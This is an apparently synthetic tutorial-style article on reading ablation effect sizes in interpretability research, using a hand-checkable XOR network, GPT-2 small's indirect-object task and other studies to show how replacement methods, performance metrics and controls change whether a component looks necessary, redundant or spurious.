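# Interpreting ablation effect sizes: necessary features, redundant backups and spurious correlates

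## What an ablation measures and the three labels read from it

Ablation is a way to find out which parts of a trained neural network a behaviour depends on. A researcher disables one part, runs the network again on the same inputs and measures how far its performance falls. The word comes from neuroscience, where it means destroying part of the brain to study what that part did. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how networks compute their outputs, ablate everything from single artificial neurons to whole layers.

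Researchers often label the removed part by the size of the drop. They call it necessary if the drop is large, redundant if the drop is partial or small, and a spurious correlate, which varies with the behaviour without helping to produce it, if the drop is near zero. This rule is quick to apply and sometimes correct, but it can also fail in ways that can't be detected from the size of the drop alone, as a network with four parts is enough to show.

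### Components, features and the residual stream

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the examples of a single neuron, an attention head, an entire layer and a direction in activation space. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component outputs on a particular input. Together, a layer's activations form a point in activation space, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

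A feature is a property of the input that a component or a direction represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this name has already occurred". One component can represent several features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to two or more distinct concepts and influence behaviour connected with each. Ablating such a neuron removes several features at once, so the drop is evidence about the neuron and only indirectly about any one feature. To remove a single feature, researchers subtract only its contribution from the layer's activation x, replacing x with x − a·d, where d is the feature's direction and a is its strength on this input.

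Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, and what an ablation can show depends partly on how a transformer combines its parts. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream and describe it as a running sum. The sum starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector, and each layer takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it. The layers alternate between attention and MLP layers. An attention layer consists of heads that run in parallel, each moving information from one token's stream to another's, while an MLP layer transforms the information within each token's stream separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in the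 vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable continuation.

At any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. Removing one head takes its term out of the sum and leaves the earlier terms unchanged. Every later layer then receives a slightly different input, which may change its output. The head's own contribution to the result is its direct effect. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the effects of these changes in later layers.

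### Effect size

To ablate a component is to replace its activation with an uninformative value while the model runs, without retraining. Zero is one such value, and the component's average over many inputs is another. Li and Janson set two conditions for a full removal: the replacement must contain no information about the current input, and the researcher must alter nothing else in the model. The effect size is then a subtraction:

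effect size = performance of the full model − performance of the ablated model

If accuracy falls from 95% to 20%, the effect size is 75 percentage points. A negative value means that the model did better without the component, which does happen. (Li and Janson subtract the other way round, because they measure loss, a quantity that rises as performance gets worse.)

Ablation compares a trained model with the same model after a part is removed. It doesn't show whether a model trained without that part might have learned another route. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) likewise distinguishes its interventions, which measure how much a running model depends on a component, from permanent pruning, which would require further training for the model to recover.

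The subtraction relies on an old idea about causes, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces to David Hume and the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E depends causally on C if E would occur given C and would not occur without it. An ablation tests the second condition. Mueller also notes that when several causes are each enough to produce the same effect, removing any one of them changes nothing, so the test misses them all.

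### The Mary and John task

Much of the evidence about ablation comes from one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the competing wrong answer is "John", the subject. A simple procedure for solving the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. The researchers generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

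They scored the model by its logit difference, also called the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts the average was 3.56, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure suits a model that computes its output from a sum of its components' contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components contribute. This is only approximate, because the model rescales the sum before it computes the logits.

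GPT-2 small scores lower under a stricter rule. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, counted a trial as a success only if the first word the model produced was exactly the right name, and it succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts. An answer such as "the" fails under their rule, whereas Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and ignored every other word.

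### From a number to a label

In the online tutorial *Ablation*, Tsugrii (2025) gives the simplest reading of effect sizes: a component is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and redundant if the behaviour survives. Tsugrii then grades three components of a model that answers "Berlin" to "The capital of Germany is". Removing the MLP in layer 8 cuts accuracy from 95% to 20%, so Tsugrii calls it critical. Removing head 7.3 (head 3 in layer 7) leaves accuracy at 60%, so Tsugrii treats it as important but not the only contributor. Removing head 9.1 has minimal effect, and Tsugrii labels it redundant, reasoning that a backup exists.

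This way of reading results is appealing because a model with 144 heads needs only one extra pass over the test set per head, and each result becomes a word that a reader can understand without knowing the network. Research papers use the same vocabulary. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), on steering a model towards a chosen language, calls a component necessary if removing it causes a large degradation while its other safeguards still hold. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) turns accuracy drops into a numerical necessity score for circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task.

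Elsewhere in the tutorial, Tsugrii writes that a component with zero effect is either unused or redundant, and that telling the two apart takes further tests. So the label on head 9.1 depends on more than its effect size. Someone who applied the three-label rule to the same measurement would call the head a spurious correlate.

The term "spurious" is ambiguous. In machine learning it often describes a shortcut feature, which the model uses even though its link to the correct answer holds only in the training data. For example, a classifier may recognise cows by the grass behind them. Removing a shortcut can cause a large drop. The rule's third label only makes sense for an unused correlate, a feature that varies with the behaviour but plays no part in producing it.

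### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour, on the inputs tested, if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour alone. Ablation tests necessity. To test sufficiency, researchers commonly give the model an input on which the behaviour does not occur, paste in the component's activation from an input on which it does, and check whether the behaviour appears. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, describes breaking components one at a time to find which must be intact, and restoring them to find which can flip the model's preference alone. *Neural FOXP2* also tests sufficiency separately, by searching for the smallest configuration that achieves 80% or 90% of the full effect.

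Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. If an output requires both of two inputs (an AND gate), breaking either one breaks the output, so both are necessary. Restoring only one of them in a broken model doesn't restore the output, so neither is sufficient. If either input is enough (an OR gate), each is sufficient because restoring it alone restores the output, but neither is necessary because breaking only one has no effect.

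Their other example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer converts the combination into "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion, so each of them is necessary. Restoring the neuron alone repairs it, because the neuron's restored value already includes the result of every earlier step. A head with a 75-point effect may likewise be one step in a long computation, and the size of the drop doesn't show how many other steps there are.

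### A network small enough to check by hand

One example is a network that must output the XOR of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The intact network is always right. It has four components of interest.

- A carries bit one, and no other component does.
- B1 carries bit two.
- B2 can replace B1 on 80% of inputs, but contributes only when B1 is missing.
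- C correlates with the label, but nothing later in the network takes C's activation as input.

If we remove A and the network treats the missing bit as 0, its output equals bit two. This matches the XOR only when bit one is 0, which is half the time, so accuracy falls to 50%. Losing bit two would also reduce accuracy to 50%. If we remove only B1, B2 still supplies bit two on 80% of inputs, and the network answers those correctly. On the other 20%, bit two is missing and half the answers are right by chance, so accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90.

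| Removed | Accuracy | Effect size | Label under the rule | Actual role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50 points | necessary | sole carrier of bit one |
| B1 | 90% | 10 points | redundant | main carrier of bit two, with a partial backup |
| B2 | 100% | 0 points | spurious correlate | backup for bit two |
| C | 100% | 0 points | spurious correlate | unused correlate |

The rule gets A and C right, and does much better on them than correlation would. Bit one by itself is statistically unrelated to the XOR, so searching for components that correlate with the label would miss A and select C, whereas ablation ranks A above C.

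B2 receives the wrong label. It is a working backup and C has no influence at all, but their effect sizes are equal. A larger sample or a finer measure would not separate them, because the network without B2 and the network without C give identical outputs on every input. Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 small, where some heads take over when others are missing.

The same ambiguity affects a result from GPT-2 small. Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for features that distinguish the model's failures on the indirect-object task from its successes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which here had 24,576 features. One feature, which an automatic labeller had described as relating to cryptographic keys, had an average activation of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones.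 It fired when the object being given was "the keys", and GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. If the feature caused the failures, removing it should have raised accuracy on the 45 prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the feature is a correlate of failure. That is probably the best guess, but the ablation does not establish it. The ablation left in place nine other features that separated failures from successes almost as sharply. If several of them carry the same information, removing one would also change nothing.

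B1's drop of 10 points is no easier to interpret. Imagine a component D in another XOR network, with no backup, which the network needs on only a fifth of its inputs. Without D, accuracy on those inputs falls to chance, and the cost is 0.20 × 50 = 10 points. More generally, if a network needs a component on a share q of inputs, and a backup covers a share r of those, then

drop = q × (1 − r) × 50 points

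B1 has q = 1 and r = 0.8, while D has q = 0.2 and r = 0. The rule labels both redundant, although nothing can replace D. Moving the cut-off between the labels would not separate them, and there is no principled place to put it. Breaking the result down by input would not separate them either, because in both cases accuracy is 50% on a fifth of the inputs and 100% on the rest.

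## Choosing what replaces the component and how the damage is measured

The effect sizes of B1 and D were exact but still did not distinguish the two components. In a real model, an effect size is less certain because it depends on what value the researcher replaces the component with and which performance measure they use to assess the damage. Changing either choice can change a component's label even when the model stays the same.

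### Four replacement values

Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. It needs no data, and it removes the component's entire output, including any part that is the same on every input. Later layers were trained with that constant part present. If a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, zero is far outside the range those layers received in training, so their response is hard to predict. Zero is also an arbitrary reference point for such a neuron.

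Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of inputs. This keeps the constant part and removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of set determines which information is lost. If every prompt in the set calls for a name as the next word, the average still encodes that a name comes next, and the ablation removes only the information about which name. The average can also be a value the component never produces. For example, a neuron that outputs only −1 or 1, equally often, has a mean of 0.

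Resample ablation copies the activation from another input, picked at random. The component does produce this value, but it comes from the wrong input. In a variant called counterfactual ablation, the researcher picks the other input deliberately. For the Mary and John prompt, it would be the same sentence with three different names, so that no name occurs twice. Li and Janson count this variant as only a partial ablation, because the other input shares most of its words with the original prompt and can reveal information about it.

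Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, replaces a component's output with a learned constant. Gradient descent starts from the mean output and adjusts the constant until the ablated model's loss on the task stops falling. The model's weights stay fixed.

### One bit, several effect sizes

A small change to the XOR network shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose bit one is 1 on 90% of inputs, while bit two is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. Component A is still the only component that carries bit one. The best way to compute the XOR without knowing bit one is to assume it is 1, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. The information in A therefore adds 10 percentage points of accuracy.

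Zero ablation sets bit one to 0, which is wrong on 90% of inputs. Each mistake flips the output, so accuracy falls to 10%. Resampling inserts bit one from another input. The inserted bit matches the true one if both are 1 (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are 0 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which gives an accuracy of 82%. Mean ablation inserts 0.9, which is neither 0 nor 1, so the result depends on how later parts of the network handle it. If they round it to 1, mean ablation does as well as inserting 1, the best constant.

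| Replacement for A | Value inserted | Accuracy | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 90 points |
| Resample | 1 on 90% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 82% | 18 points |
| Mean, if rounded | 0.9 | 90% | 10 points |
| Optimal | 1 | 90% | 10 points |

A has no backup in any row, but under the three-label rule it would count as necessary after a zero ablation and redundant after an optimal one. The methods give different results here because some wrong values do more harm than others. With the balanced bits of the original network, inserting 0, 1 or a random bit would cause the same 50-point drop.

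### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson define the effect size as a loss gap. For a model M and a component A,

Δ(M, A) = P(M without A) − P(M)

where P is the average loss over the task's inputs. They measure loss against the full model's own predictions, using the KL divergence, a quantity that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The full model agrees with itself perfectly, so P(M) is zero and the gap is simply the average divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the original ones. Unlike a difference in accuracy, it can never be negative.

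According to Li and Janson, an ablation can enlarge this gap in two ways. One is deletion, the loss of information about the current input. The other is what they call spoofing, in which the inserted value adds false information. Spoofing may lead the model to process the input as if it were a different one. It may also create a combination of activations that never occurred in training, which can make later activations incoherent.

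Their example is a classifier that relies on one component to distinguish two possible inputs and always gives its chosen label a probability of 1. If the component's information disappeared, the best prediction would give each label a probability of one half, and the loss would be log 2, about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier loses the same information but gives the wrong label a probability of 1, so the loss is infinite.

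They argue for replacing the component with the constant that gives the lowest loss. If two ablations both remove everything the component conveys about the current input but one does more damage, the extra damage can't come from lost information, because the other ablation lost that information too. The best estimate of how much the information mattered is therefore the smallest gap that any complete removal produces.

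Some constant always reaches this minimum. Let g(a) be the loss when the constant a replaces the component on every input. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, as in resampling, its expected loss is an average of values of g, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. In the XOR example, resampling inserts a 1 nine times in ten, with an effect of 10 points, and a 0 otherwise, with an effect of 90, so its average effect is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 points. The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the input.

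The minimum can still contain some spoofing. Li and Janson concede that a component that always conveys exact information may have no value that means "unknown". The XOR network is an example, since it outputs a definite 0 or 1 whatever value we insert. Even its optimal gap would be infinite under KL divergence, because the network would give the correct answer zero probability on a tenth of the inputs.

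Another drawback of optimisation, and one that matters more for redundancy, is that the trained constant may activate a route through the network that the intact model doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson raise this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. It is hard to dismiss for GPT-2 small, which does have backup heads. A small optimal gap shows that the model can perform the task about as well without the component's information, but not that the intact model doesn't use that information.

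One could instead train the model to cope with missing parts. Dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero, trains later layers to treat a zero as missing information, so zero ablation then measures deletion fairly well. But this produces a different model from the one under study. As Li and Janson point out, it also encourages the model to spread a computation over several components, so the method adds redundancy to the model whose components the researcher is trying to measure.

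### How far the methods differ in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary and John task, ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs. For the median component, the optimal constant gave an effect size that was 11.1% of zero ablation's, 17.7% of resampling's and 33.0% of mean ablation's. If their argument is right, most of what the older methods measured on this task was damage from false information.

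The ranking of components varied less between methods than the size of their effects did. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation (1 for an identical order, 0 for an unrelated one) was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. A list of the most important heads would therefore look broadly similar under several methods, but a fixed cut-off, such as "necessary above a loss of 0.1", would select very different numbers of heads.

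The choice of replacement also affects how good a whole circuit appears. The circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand looks poor when mean, resample or counterfactual ablation removes everything outside it, because an automatic search finds smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, reasoning that researchers who studied the mechanism closely probably picked the right components. That is plausible, but it assumes that the hand-built circuit is good, which such tests are partly meant to check.

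### Published circuits under other replacements

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking how well the rest performs. The score is called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues reported it as the share of the logit difference that survives:

faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference of the circuit alone) / (logit difference of the full model)

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed the score with small changes in procedure. The original test used mean ablation, with averages taken over prompts containing three different names. Resampling from the same kind of prompt gave systematically lower scores, as did ablating at every token position instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies. Scores rose substantially when they cut individual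 connections between components and left each component's other connections intact. With the circuit's own token positions, this version had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. This last result is the most awkward because it tests the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.

Small methodological details also shifted the score. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute each average, and the original study had used only about seven per template. It was also higher when Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages, instead of dividing one average by the other. For example, if the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the average margins are 2.25 and 2, which gives a faithfulness of 89%. The separate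 percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. When the full model's margin on a prompt is near zero, that prompt's percentage can be large enough to dominate the average, which probably explains why some individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

These tests replace most of the model at once, so they overstate the sensitivity of an experiment that removes a single head. Two other cases from the same paper also apply to single ablations, because they concern what the replacement value contains.

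A circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Mean ablation of the whole model gave roughly that accuracy, while resampling gave 0% because the substitute prompts always named an athlete from a different sport, so the inserted activations pointed to a wrong answer every time. Accuracy below chance is a useful warning sign, since lost information alone can't produce it.

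The other case is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly, because a tool called Tracr compiled it from a short program. At each position it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection in it carries several kinds of information, but the program uses only the position of each token. This positional information is the same in every input, so resampling replaces it with an identical copy and the model works as before. Zero ablation deletes it and the model fails, so the connection counts as necessary only under zero ablation.

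An earlier study used zero ablation to define the correct circuit, then tested three circuit-finding algorithms that relied on resampling. None recovered the full circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead used resampling to define the correct circuit, and applied all three algorithms to individual connections, each recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that a set of prompts defines a task only once the researcher has also chosen an ablation. For the Mary and John circuit, they recommend zero ablation to someone who wants to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation to someone who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model selects the right name. This gives researchers a reason besides loss to prefer one method over another. Like the mean, the optimal constant may keep the information that a name comes next. If it does, the measured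 gap will be small for a component that only supplies that information.

### An advantage that appears only under resampling

A more recent experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret a disagreement between methods. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, added a mixed control condition, and searched for a circuit in each of the five conditions. The circuits differed, which might suggest that models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

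To test this, they started from the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in one condition only. If these extra connections did specialised work, they should have raised accuracy mostly on the band they came from. Under resampling they helped every band almost equally. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, for example, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. The remaining advantage for the own band was small but statistically significant in all five models. The researchers then repeated the test with zero and mean ablation. Subtracting the boosts they report gives the following advantages, in accuracy points:

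| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage to resampling itself, because the advantage disappears under zero ablation and is not significant under mean ablation. Their table is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Zero ablation reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to half a percent or less, and a model that almost never answers correctly can't do noticeably better on one band than on another. Only the two smallest models are informative under zero ablation, and one of them kept about half of the advantage. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was larger than under resampling, although it was too variable to be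 significant and the shared connections on their own scored close to zero.

In their second task, the models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Pythia-410M showed a significant own-band advantage of 1.9 points under resampling and a nonsignificant one of 0.2 points under zero ablation. But the difference between the two methods, tested directly, was not significant (p = 0.22). The researchers warn that finding a significant result under one intervention but not another is not evidence that the interventions disagree. The same caution applies to their copying task.

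Their main conclusion is more secure. On the copying task, other bands benefited 81–97% as much as the own band under resampling and 66–96% as much under mean ablation. Under zero ablation the figure was 99.8% in Pythia-160M, the only model where both the boost and the accuracy were large enough to give a meaningful ratio. The methods therefore agreed on the large effect, and the dispute is over a remaining effect of two or three points.

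### When to expect agreement

A simplified model helps to predict when the methods will agree. Suppose that a component outputs a single number with mean μ and variance σ², that the model's output changes by w for each unit of this number, and that we measure damage by the average squared change in the output. Then

- mean ablation causes damage of w²σ²
- resampling causes damage of 2w²σ²
- zero ablation causes damage of w²(σ² + μ²)

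Resampling does twice the damage of mean ablation because the original value and the inserted one both vary. This holds for every component, so the two methods rank components the same way. Zero ablation is identical to mean ablation if μ is zero, but a component with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 appears 101 times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation. The mean is also the optimal constant here. Li and Janson derive this for any model whose output is linear in the component, and it explains why mean ablation is often a sensible default.

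GPT-2 small is not linear in this way, since its optimal gaps were typically a third of its mean-ablation gaps. Still, the simplified model gives some guidance. The methods are likely to agree closely if the researcher removes one component from a large model, the component's average output is near zero and the inserted value stays close to the usual range. They should also agree on a component whose removal reduces the model to guessing, provided that the replacement does not favour a wrong answer. They are likely to disagree if the component has a large constant part, the ablation covers many components or the effect is only a few points.

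Checking whether a component's label depends on the replacement method takes little compute. Researchers can calculate μ and σ from activations the experiment has already produced, and a second replacement method only doubles the number of passes through the model. If the label changes between methods, it should at least name the method used. The reason for the change may also be informative. For example, a large effect from zero ablation but a negligible one from resampling suggests that the component supplies something constant, as the connection in the Tracr model does.

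### Accuracy, log-probability and logit difference

The measure of performance matters as much as the replacement. Accuracy is the share of prompts that the model gets right. If we compare only the two names on the Mary and John task, this is the share of prompts with a positive margin. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it doesn't reflect changes that leave the margin on the same side of zero. If an ablation lowers a margin from 6 to 0.1, the prompt still counts as a success.

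Accuracy is uninformative near its limits. An ablation can't lower accuracy that is already at the floor, and near the ceiling it can do a lot of damage before any answer changes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) gives examples of both from GPT-2 small, which scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task and 99.5% on a copying task. Its average log-probability for the right answer (−7.44 and −0.83, respectively) could still rise or fall on both tasks.

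Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. It equals the right token's logit minus a term that combines the logits of the whole vocabulary:

log p(right) = logit(right) − log Σ exp(logit)

The log-probability of the correct token falls if any competing token gains, not only the one the researcher chose for comparison. If an ablation leaves the logits of "Mary" and "John" unchanged but makes "the" more probable than either, the log-probability of "Mary" falls, but the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" doesn't change.

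Contributions to the logit difference roughly add up, but changes in log-probability do so only when the model is doing badly. For a model with two possible answers, log p = −log(1 + e^(−margin)), where the margin is the logit difference between the correct answer and the other one. Lowering the margin from 3 to 2 reduces log p by 0.08, and lowering it from 3 to 1 reduces log p by 0.26, which is 1.7 times the sum of two separate losses of 0.08. When the margin is far below zero, lowering it by one more unit reduces log p by about one unit.

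An average logit difference does not show how the damage is distributed across prompts. Lowering the margin by 1 on every prompt and lowering it by 10 on a tenth of the prompts give the same average. If the margins initially average about 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the first change lowers accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, and the second, applied to a random tenth, lowers it by 10.

The KL divergence that Li and Janson use measures how far the predictions have moved from the original ones, whether for better or worse. In their example, a model computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that neither helps nor hurts on average. Removing the source of the noise changes the predictions and so raises the KL divergence, but it doesn't change the average loss measured against the correct answers. They prefer the KL divergence because they want to explain what the model does, including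 its mistakes. Showing that a component is necessary for answering correctly requires a measure based on the correct answers.

### Accuracy as a curved function of the margin

The curve that relates accuracy to the margin can produce an apparent backup where none exists. Suppose that the margins on a set of prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Two components each add exactly 1 to the margin on every prompt, and neither reacts when the other is missing. Accuracy is the share of the distribution above zero:

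accuracy = Φ(mean margin / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The intact model scores Φ(3) = 99.87%. Removing either component lowers the mean margin to 2 and accuracy to Φ(2) = 97.72%, a drop of 2.1 points. Removing both gives Φ(1) = 84.13%, a drop of 15.7 points. The joint drop is 3.7 times the sum of the separate drops.

Removing either component alone lowers the logit difference by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2, so the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. Accuracy falls only a little after the first removal because most prompts still have a logit difference above zero. But their margin is now smaller, so the second removal pushes many more prompts below zero. A researcher who saw only the accuracies might reasonably infer that each component is a backup for the other, since mutual backups would also produce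 small separate effects and a large joint effect.

The same two components give other patterns if the model starts from a different margin.

| Mean margin at the start | Accuracy at the start | Drop from removing one | Drop from removing both | Joint drop ÷ sum of separate drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 2.1 points | 15.7 points | 3.7 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 13.6 points | 47.7 points | 1.8 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 34.1 points | 68.3 points | 1.0 |
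| 0 | 50.0% | 34.1 points | 47.7 points | 0.7 |

A component worth one unit of margin would count as negligible in the first row and important in the third, because the slope of the curve changes with the mean margin. The slope also explains why the joint drop in the last row is smaller than the sum, which could also be mistaken for a sign that the two components are steps in a single route, where removing the second adds little once the first is gone. The curve is about 90 times as steep at a mean margin of 0 as at 3, and a comparison of accuracy drops between an easy task and a hard one largely reflects this difference.

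GPT-2 small is in the misleading range. If its margins on the Mary and John task were normally distributed, the average of 3.56 and the accuracy of 99.3% would imply a standard deviation of about 1.45. Removing either of two independent components that each add one unit to the margin would then lower accuracy by 3.2 points, while removing both would lower it by 13.4 points, or 2.1 times the sum of the separate drops. The exact ratio will differ because margins need not be normal, and because components contribute more on some prompts than on others, so removing them changes the spread as well as the mean. But any model with nearly perfect accuracy can similarly lose some of its margin before its accuracy falls much.

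If a study reports only accuracies, a reader can partly undo the curvature by applying the inverse of Φ, which converts accuracies of 99.87%, 97.72% and 84.13% back to the equally spaced values 3, 2 and 1. This works poorly near 100% accuracy, where the correction matters most. With 200 prompts, the intact model in the example would have about a three in four chance of getting every prompt right, and the inverse of Φ at 100% is infinite. It is safer to record the margin on each prompt during the experiment, since accuracy can be computed from the margins afterwards.

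## When a large drop shows that a feature is necessary

A large drop after an ablation, on a measure with room to fall, shows that the behaviour needs the removed component only if other causes of the drop can be ruled out. The code may have removed something else, or removing almost any component may do as much damage. The network may be fragile at that point, so that any disturbance of the same size would hurt performance, whatever the component had computed. The component may also matter equally for every task, in which case we learn little from the drop about the task under study.

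### Removing the intended component

Each attention layer of GPT-2 small joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one long list, multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each number in the projection's output can depend on all 12 heads, so to remove one head, a researcher must set its part of the list to zero before the projection. Zeroing a stretch of the same length after the projection removes part of every head's contribution.

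Suppose a layer has two heads, which output 3 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Without the first head, the layer should output 1 and −1. Zeroing the sum after the projection instead gives 0 and 2, which removes the second head's contribution to the sum and leaves the first head's contribution to the difference.

Juli Huang found this mistake in an existing program and measured its consequences in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims*. In the copying task, the prompt given to GPT-2 small was four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the correct next word was the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, effect sizes from the mistaken and correct methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation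 was 0.001, again with no overlap.

The wrong intervention still changes the model's output and produces a ranking of heads, so the mistake isn't obvious from the results. Huang therefore tests the code before the experiment starts, checking that the intervention zeroes only the intended head's part of the list and that the original output returns when the intervention is switched off.

### Matched controls and held-out prompts

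With the correct method, Huang picked the five heads whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right word on 100 prompts, then measured their effects again on 100 others. The second set was needed because the largest estimates in the first set are likely to be overestimates. Even if no head had any effect, the five highest of 144 estimates would average about two standard errors above zero by chance. On new prompts, the same five heads would average about zero.

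The selected heads kept their effect on the held-out prompts, where removing one of them reduced the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats (units of the natural logarithm) on average, cutting its probability by about a third. To measure how much of this loss any such removal would cause, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads as a matched control. The average loss for these sets was 0.029 nats, and 90% of them fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where a disturbance passes through most of the network, so Huang also drew 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads. The average loss for those sets was 0.051 nats.

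No set in either control reached 0.412. The p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random sets and k is the number that did at least as much damage as the selected heads. With k = 0 and B = 1,000, p is 0.001, the smallest value this test can give.

This control is easier to pass than the p-value suggests. The ranking of the heads hardly changed between the two sets of prompts (rank correlation 0.974), and no five heads can have a higher average effect than the top five, so the selected heads were almost certain to beat random ones. The result therefore shows that the heads' effects are real and unequal, but not why these heads matter. Huang used only zero ablation, so part of the 0.412 nats may come from removing output that is the same on every prompt.

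The same control works for larger sets of components. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), researchers disabled between 0.5% and 2% of the units in two language models and scored the models on a clinical test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Disabling units that the researchers had linked to a type of aphasia did more damage than disabling an equal number chosen at random.

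### A perturbation of equal size

Comparing a head with other heads doesn't control for the size of the disturbance, since some heads have much larger outputs than others. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) built a control from the removed component itself. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the patches of an image in sequence and keep a running summary. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six of each.

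Mean ablation of a block with output x and average output x̄ is the same as adding a perturbation Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. The control, which Kousar and Zia call a shuffled null, adds the same numbers in a different order. If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), the null might add (0, 2, 3, −1). Both perturbations have length √14 and enter at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer points in a direction related to what the block computed. The new order stays fixed for all images, and the researchers average the results over ten such orders. They then define the content effect of the block:

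C = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the real ablation

C is positive if the real ablation does more harm than a shuffled perturbation of the same size.

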